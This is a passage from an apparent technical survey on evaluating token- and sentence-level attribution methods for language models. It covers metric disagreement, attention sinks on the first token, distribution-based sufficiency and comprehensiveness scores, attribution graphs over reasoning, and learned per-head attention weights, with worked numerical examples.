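This agrees with Liu and colleagues' tests, in which gradients also improved attention a great deal, and it comes from a metric built on a different principle. But SaCo replaces one group at a time, so two groups with redundant evidence can both appear to have no effect. Its scores also depend on the number of groups. Last-layer attention scored .32 with five groups and .14 with twenty. SaCo correlated only weakly with the existing metrics (.18 to .22), which shows that it measures something different, but not that it is more accurate.

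### Reporting the disagreement

Averaging the ranks can hide a conflict between metrics. In Chan and colleagues' example, integrated gradients would come first with an average rank of 2, although neither metric ranked it first. LIME and leave-one-out would each average 2.5, and the plain gradient 3. A reader who saw only the averages could not tell that the metrics disagreed about LIME.

When metrics disagree, an evaluator can report each one separately, with its random baseline and the share of texts on which the attributions tie. It also helps to choose the main metric before seeing the results, based on what the explanation is for. The flip metric deserves more weight when the goal is to learn how much of a text must be removed before the decision changes, and sufficiency when the goal is to find a short extract that supports the prediction.

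The evaluator can then claim only the parts of the ranking that hold on every reasonable metric. For the snippet about the cop story, the evaluator would report that LIME's ranking flipped the decision after the fewest deletions, leave-one-out's top words best preserved the prediction, and integrated gradients did better than the plain gradient on both metrics.

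## Scoring attributions in models that generate text

Most of the metrics described so far measure the probability of one class, but a language model that generates text has no fixed class. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. An attribution explains one step, so a 200-token answer has 200 attributions. The evaluator has to decide which steps to score and what counts as a change in the output.

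### Choosing which tokens to explain

Some generation steps are almost useless for testing an attribution. After "the acting was superb from start to", nearly any model will write "finish", even when most of the review is gone. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that faithfulness means little for such tokens, because any explanation can pass the test. They recommend building test sets in which an earlier word clearly affects the predicted word. For example, changing "delicious" to "awful" in "The soup was delicious, but the service was" should change the prediction.

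Averaging over a whole answer obscures the effect on the tokens that depend on the prompt. Suppose only two of an answer's ten tokens do. If deleting the words a good attribution ranks highest lowers the probability of those two tokens by .50 each, and deleting random words lowers it by .10 each, the averages over all ten tokens are .10 and .02.

Sampling causes another problem because it can change which word the attribution explains. With a different random seed, the model may write "good" instead of "great". Amara and colleagues suggest explaining the distribution over the most likely tokens instead of only the sampled token.

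A model can also answer from memory. Suppose a passage states that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and the prompt asks for the year. The model might give "1889" a probability of .97 with the passage and .94 without it. Deleting the sentence that gives the date then lowers the probability by only .03, even if the model copied the date from it. This is the problem of redundant evidence, except that one copy is in the model's weights, where the evaluator can't delete it.

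One check is to ask each question without its passage and set aside those that the model still answers. Another is to use tasks whose answers exist only in the prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, gave models lists of facts about a person and told them to write a biography from those facts alone. This helps, but the instruction can't stop a model from using information from its training about someone famous.

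### Attention on the first token

In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. In many of these models, heads put a large share of their attention on the first token regardless of its meaning. The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and weight placed on a token with a short value vector has little effect on the head's output. BERT's separator token, which has large weights and short value vectors, seems to play a similar role.

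Dividing by the largest weight distorts raw attention scores. Suppose five tokens have attention weights of .80, .08, .04, .04 and .04, where the first token is not a word of the review and the second is "superb". The scaled scores are 1, .10, .05, .05 and .05. "Superb" has the highest weight of any word in the review, but a soft metric that keeps tokens in proportion to their scores would keep it only one time in ten. If the evaluator drops the first token before scaling, "superb" gets 1 and the others get .50.

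When a hard cut-off selects the top-scoring tokens, the first token takes one of the places. Deleting it may also disturb the model for reasons unrelated to evidence, because many heads lose the position where they usually put spare attention. If an evaluator ranks sentences by adding up their token scores, the opening sentence can come first only because it contains this token.

In chat models, the first token is usually a special marker, so leaving it out of the ranking loses no evidence. The evaluator should then keep it in every altered input, including those for the random baseline.

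### Comparing whole output distributions

Zhao and Shan introduced ReAGent in 2024, a perturbation attribution for generative models. It replaces tokens with words that a RoBERTa model predicts for the same place and measures how the output changes. They evaluated attributions with versions of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the soft metrics used for classifiers, that compare the model's entire output distribution before and after the damage. The comparison uses the *Hellinger distance*:

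H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × √ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the probabilities of vocabulary token i given the intact prompt and the damaged prompt. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

The Hellinger distance can detect changes that the chosen token's probability misses. Suppose the model wrote "good", which had a probability of .40, while "great" had .50. After some deletions, "good" still has .40, but "bad" now has the .50 that "great" had. The distance between the two distributions is .71. However, the distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a deletion made the chosen token more or less likely and cannot detect sign violations.

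Huang and Chan give the two metrics as:

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

H₀ is the distance between the model's original output and its output when every prompt embedding is set to zero. For H_keep, each token is kept with a probability equal to its score, and for H_remove, the probability is 1 minus the score. Higher values are better for both metrics.

This version randomly keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding, whereas the classifier version zeroes individual elements of it. The altered prompts therefore have whole words missing, as in ordinary deletion. Soft-NC also has no upper limit. In one of Huang and Chan's tests on Mistral, ReAGent scored 1.26 on SST-2, which means removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them.

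### Holding the number of retained words equal

Like the classifier versions, these metrics favour attributions with larger scores, which keep more of the prompt for Soft-NS. Huang and Chan measured this on IMDb reviews with Llama:

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | .032 |
| Attention | 17 | .052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | .089 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | .086 |
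| Gradient | 21 | .087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | .138 |
| Random scores | 80 | .132 |

Random scores beat attention by .132 to .052, but they also kept almost five times as many words, so the comparison cannot show which method chose better words.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each attribution and text so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

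Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. For example, suppose attention and random scores rate a four-word review, and the target is .30:

| Word | Attention | Attention, α = ½ | Random | Random, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | .49 | .70 | .60 | .36 |
| film | .09 | .30 | .20 | .04 |
| with | .01 | .10 | .80 | .64 |
| music | .01 | .10 | .40 | .16 |
| Words kept on average | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

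Before the correction, the random scores keep "superb" more often than attention does (60% against 49%), but they also keep more of the other words. After the correction, both keep 1.2 words on average, and attention keeps "superb" about twice as often as the random scores do. The power never changes the ranking of the words.

Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets from .05 to .95, with three random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction has limits, because raising a score of exactly 0 or 1 to a power does not change it. If an attribution gives half the tokens a score of 0, its average cannot rise above .50, so the evaluator cannot match it with the others at higher targets.

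Averaged over five datasets, three for classification and two for open-ended text, the corrected scores were:

| Model | Attention, sufficiency | Random, sufficiency | Attention, comprehensiveness | Random, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | .493 | .427 | .768 | .779 |
| Mistral 7B | .461 | .365 | .507 | .499 |
| Llama 70B | .619 | .510 | .416 | .377 |

Attention now beats random scores on sufficiency in all three models. On comprehensiveness, it is slightly worse than random in the smaller Llama, barely better in Mistral and clearly better only in the 70B model.

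These results need an independent replication. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Grad-ELLM*, random scores beat attention on corrected sufficiency as well, by .379 to .278 in Llama and by .333 to .307 in Mistral. The first token could explain part of attention's lead in the revised figures. The model may need this token to work normally, and an attribution that gives it a very high score almost always keeps it, while random scores often drop it. A random baseline that always keeps the first token would test this.

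Huang and Chan also test their own method, Grad-ELLM, which is close to attention × gradient with negative scores set to zero. It differs mainly in replacing the softmax weights with query-key similarities rescaled to the range 0 to 1, which spreads the scores over more tokens. They chose the number of layers to combine, from 1 to 32, separately for each dataset and model, using the same corrected metrics they report. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods without such tuning, but it does not affect the comparison between attention and random scores.

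Their ordinary deletion and insertion tests are kinder to attention. They deleted or restored tokens in steps of 5% and measured how often the decision flipped, averaged over IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ. More flips are better for deletion and fewer are better for insertion:

| Attribution | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama | Insertion, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .276 | .302 | .152 | .143 |
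| Input × gradient | .265 | .260 | .144 | .143 |
| Integrated gradients | .245 | .252 | .153 | .152 |
| Value Zeroing | .286 | .283 | .150 | .162 |
| Grad-ELLM | .269 | .271 | .175 | .174 |
| Random scores | .231 | .238 | .213 | .224 |

Attention is clearly better than random on every measure and has the best deletion score in Mistral. It does well on sentiment, but on BoolQ input × gradient has the better deletion score in both models (.296 against .239 in Llama). Together with the soft metrics, this suggests that last-layer attention ranks tokens reasonably well on some tasks, but that the sizes of its weights don't accurately reflect how much each token matters.

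### Fixed or recomputed attention

When an evaluator zeroes a token's embedding, the model normally computes new attention weights for the modified prompt. The output can then change because the token's content is gone or because the attention weights are different. Huang and Chan separate these two effects with a *fixed-routing* test. They store the attention weights from the intact prompt and reuse them for the modified one, so that only the content changes. Jain and Wallace had done the reverse, keeping the vectors and altering the weights.

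Suppose a head puts .7 of its attention on "superb" and .3 on "film", and that their value vectors, before weighting, add 3 and 1 to the log-odds of a positive answer. The weighted sum is 2.4. If the evaluator zeroes "superb" and holds the weights constant, the sum falls to .3. If the model instead recomputes the weights as .2 and .8, the sum falls only to .8, because the larger weight on "film" offsets part of the loss.

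With fixed weights, attention beat random scores on both metrics in both of the smaller models. On sufficiency, attention scored .569 to random's .482 in Llama and .542 to .476 in Mistral, but on comprehensiveness in Mistral it led by only .609 to .602. Input × gradient matched or beat attention on all four averages, by at most .013. Huang and Chan conclude that some attended words have little effect on the output. That seems right, though input × gradient's lead over attention is small compared with attention's lead over random scores on sufficiency.

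Recomputing attention is better for finding out what the model would do without certain words. Keeping attention fixed isolates the contribution of those words' content, but it combines attention weights from one text with vectors from another, which never happens in ordinary use.

### Following influence through the generated text

A model that reasons before it answers may take the evidence from the prompt early on and then rely on its own notes. An attribution of the final answer to the prompt alone misses this route. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, therefore score every generated sentence against the prompt and against the sentences generated before it. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. The results form a graph, with a matrix A of direct influences, and the total influence is:

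Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The terms add up the paths of one step, two steps and so on. This resembles attention rollout, but the steps run between sentences instead of layers.

Suppose a model writes one sentence of reasoning, which takes .9 of its influence from prompt sentence 1 and .1 from prompt sentence 2. The answer takes .8 from that reasoning, .2 from prompt sentence 2 and nothing directly from prompt sentence 1. The direct scores are 0 for sentence 1 and .2 for sentence 2, so sentence 2 ranks first. With the graph, sentence 1 gets .8 × .9 = .72 and sentence 2 gets .2 + .8 × .1 = .28, so sentence 1 ranks first.

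To test the graph, Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, in order of rank, and measured the probability of the original output. A low area under the curve is good. For Llama 3 8B, the areas on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, and on school mathematics problems were:

| Attribution | MorehopQA, direct | MorehopQA, graph | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, graph |
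|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | .474 | .412 | .429 | .412 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | .470 | .418 | .429 | .409 |
| ReAGent | .358 | .319 | .277 | .218 |
| Sentence perturbation | .341 | .307 | .285 | .221 |

The graph improved the score in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and a fact-listing task and 16% on mathematics. Results varied a lot between individual texts, but the consistency across comparisons suggests that the improvement is real.

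The evidence for attention is weaker, since Walker and Ewetz tested it only in combination with integrated gradients. When both used the graph, integrated gradients alone had a better area than the combination in seven of the eight pairings of model and dataset. Both versions did much worse than sentence perturbation. Part of that gap may arise because sentence perturbation, like the evaluation, replaces the text it removes with end-of-text tokens. The tables have no random baseline.

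### Deleting whole sentences

Deleting sentences rather than tokens leaves the rest of the prompt grammatical and needs far fewer model runs. To measure the effect of a deletion, the evaluator can hold the original answer fixed and record how much less likely it becomes. Rezaee and colleagues instead let the model write a new answer and use a separate model to check whether the new answer still implies the sentence they want to explain.

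*Generative sufficiency* measures how much of an answer sentence's meaning remains when the prompt contains only the selected sentences. *Generative comprehensiveness* measures how much remains when those sentences are removed, so lower is better, unlike in ERASER's version. Regenerating the answer allows for paraphrases but adds sampling randomness.

The choice of cut-off also affects this test. Rezaee and colleagues select every sentence with a score above zero. Softmax gives a positive weight to every token the model can attend to, so raw attention would select the entire prompt under this rule, and the test would not measure how well attention ranks the sentences.

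On the biographies, they also checked whether each method's top sentence fell within the two highest score levels of other methods. Attention rollout's top sentence did so for string matching in 99.6% of cases, but for leave-one-out in only 11.9%. For raw last-layer attention, the figures were 90.5% and 43.2%. Rollout may favour the start of the prompt, where a person's name is likely to be, and names recur throughout a biography. The comparison should be read with some caution, because string matching's top sentence agreed perfectly with every white-box method in the table, even those that rarely agreed with one another.

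In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used sentence deletion to test whether an open model can be used to explain a closed one. For eleven models, they removed one sentence at a time from BoolQ prompts and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". The deletion effects had a median squared correlation of .451 between models, so one model's effects accounted for about 45% of the variation in another's. When they removed single words instead, the median was .168. Average attention was much more consistent across open models, with a median of .904.

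Yet attention in the open models explained almost none of the deletion effects. The median squared correlation was .002 for attention and .003 for rollout. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that similar attention patterns are not evidence that models rely on the same inputs. The first token may contribute to the similarity, since heads in many models attend strongly to it regardless of the text.

The figure of .002 is weaker evidence against attention as a ranking of importance. The sign of a deletion effect depends on whether the sentence supports "true" or "false", while attention is never negative. Suppose four sentences have effects of 2, −2, .1 and −.1 and attention weights of .45, .45, .05 and .05. Attention separates the important sentences from the unimportant ones perfectly, but its correlation with the signed effects is zero. A fairer test would use the absolute size of the effects.

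Chlenski and colleagues compared another internal signal, the distance that a deletion moves the model's final vector, with the size of the deletion's effect in another model. The distance explained 10.8% of the variation in effect size across all sentences, and 42.5% for sentences from the passage alone. Attention might also score better with instructions and other fixed text left out.

### Learning which heads to trust

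In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give each attention head its own coefficient instead of averaging attention over heads. They delete parts of many prompts, measure how the probability of the generated text changes, and fit the coefficients so that the weighted attention scores predict those changes. Explaining a new output then requires no further deletions.

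Suppose one head puts .9 of its attention on source A and .1 on source B, while another puts .2 on A and .8 on B. The plain average is .55 for A and .45 for B. If the training shows that the first head hardly affects the output, its coefficient might be .1 and the second head's .9. The weighted scores are then .27 for A and .73 for B, which reverses the ranking.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that an attention-based method trained on deletion effects works about as well as methods that need many deletions for every explanation. This supports the view that raw attention performs poorly partly because of how evaluators combine the heads. But the training gives the method the same built-in advantage in a deletion test that LIME has.
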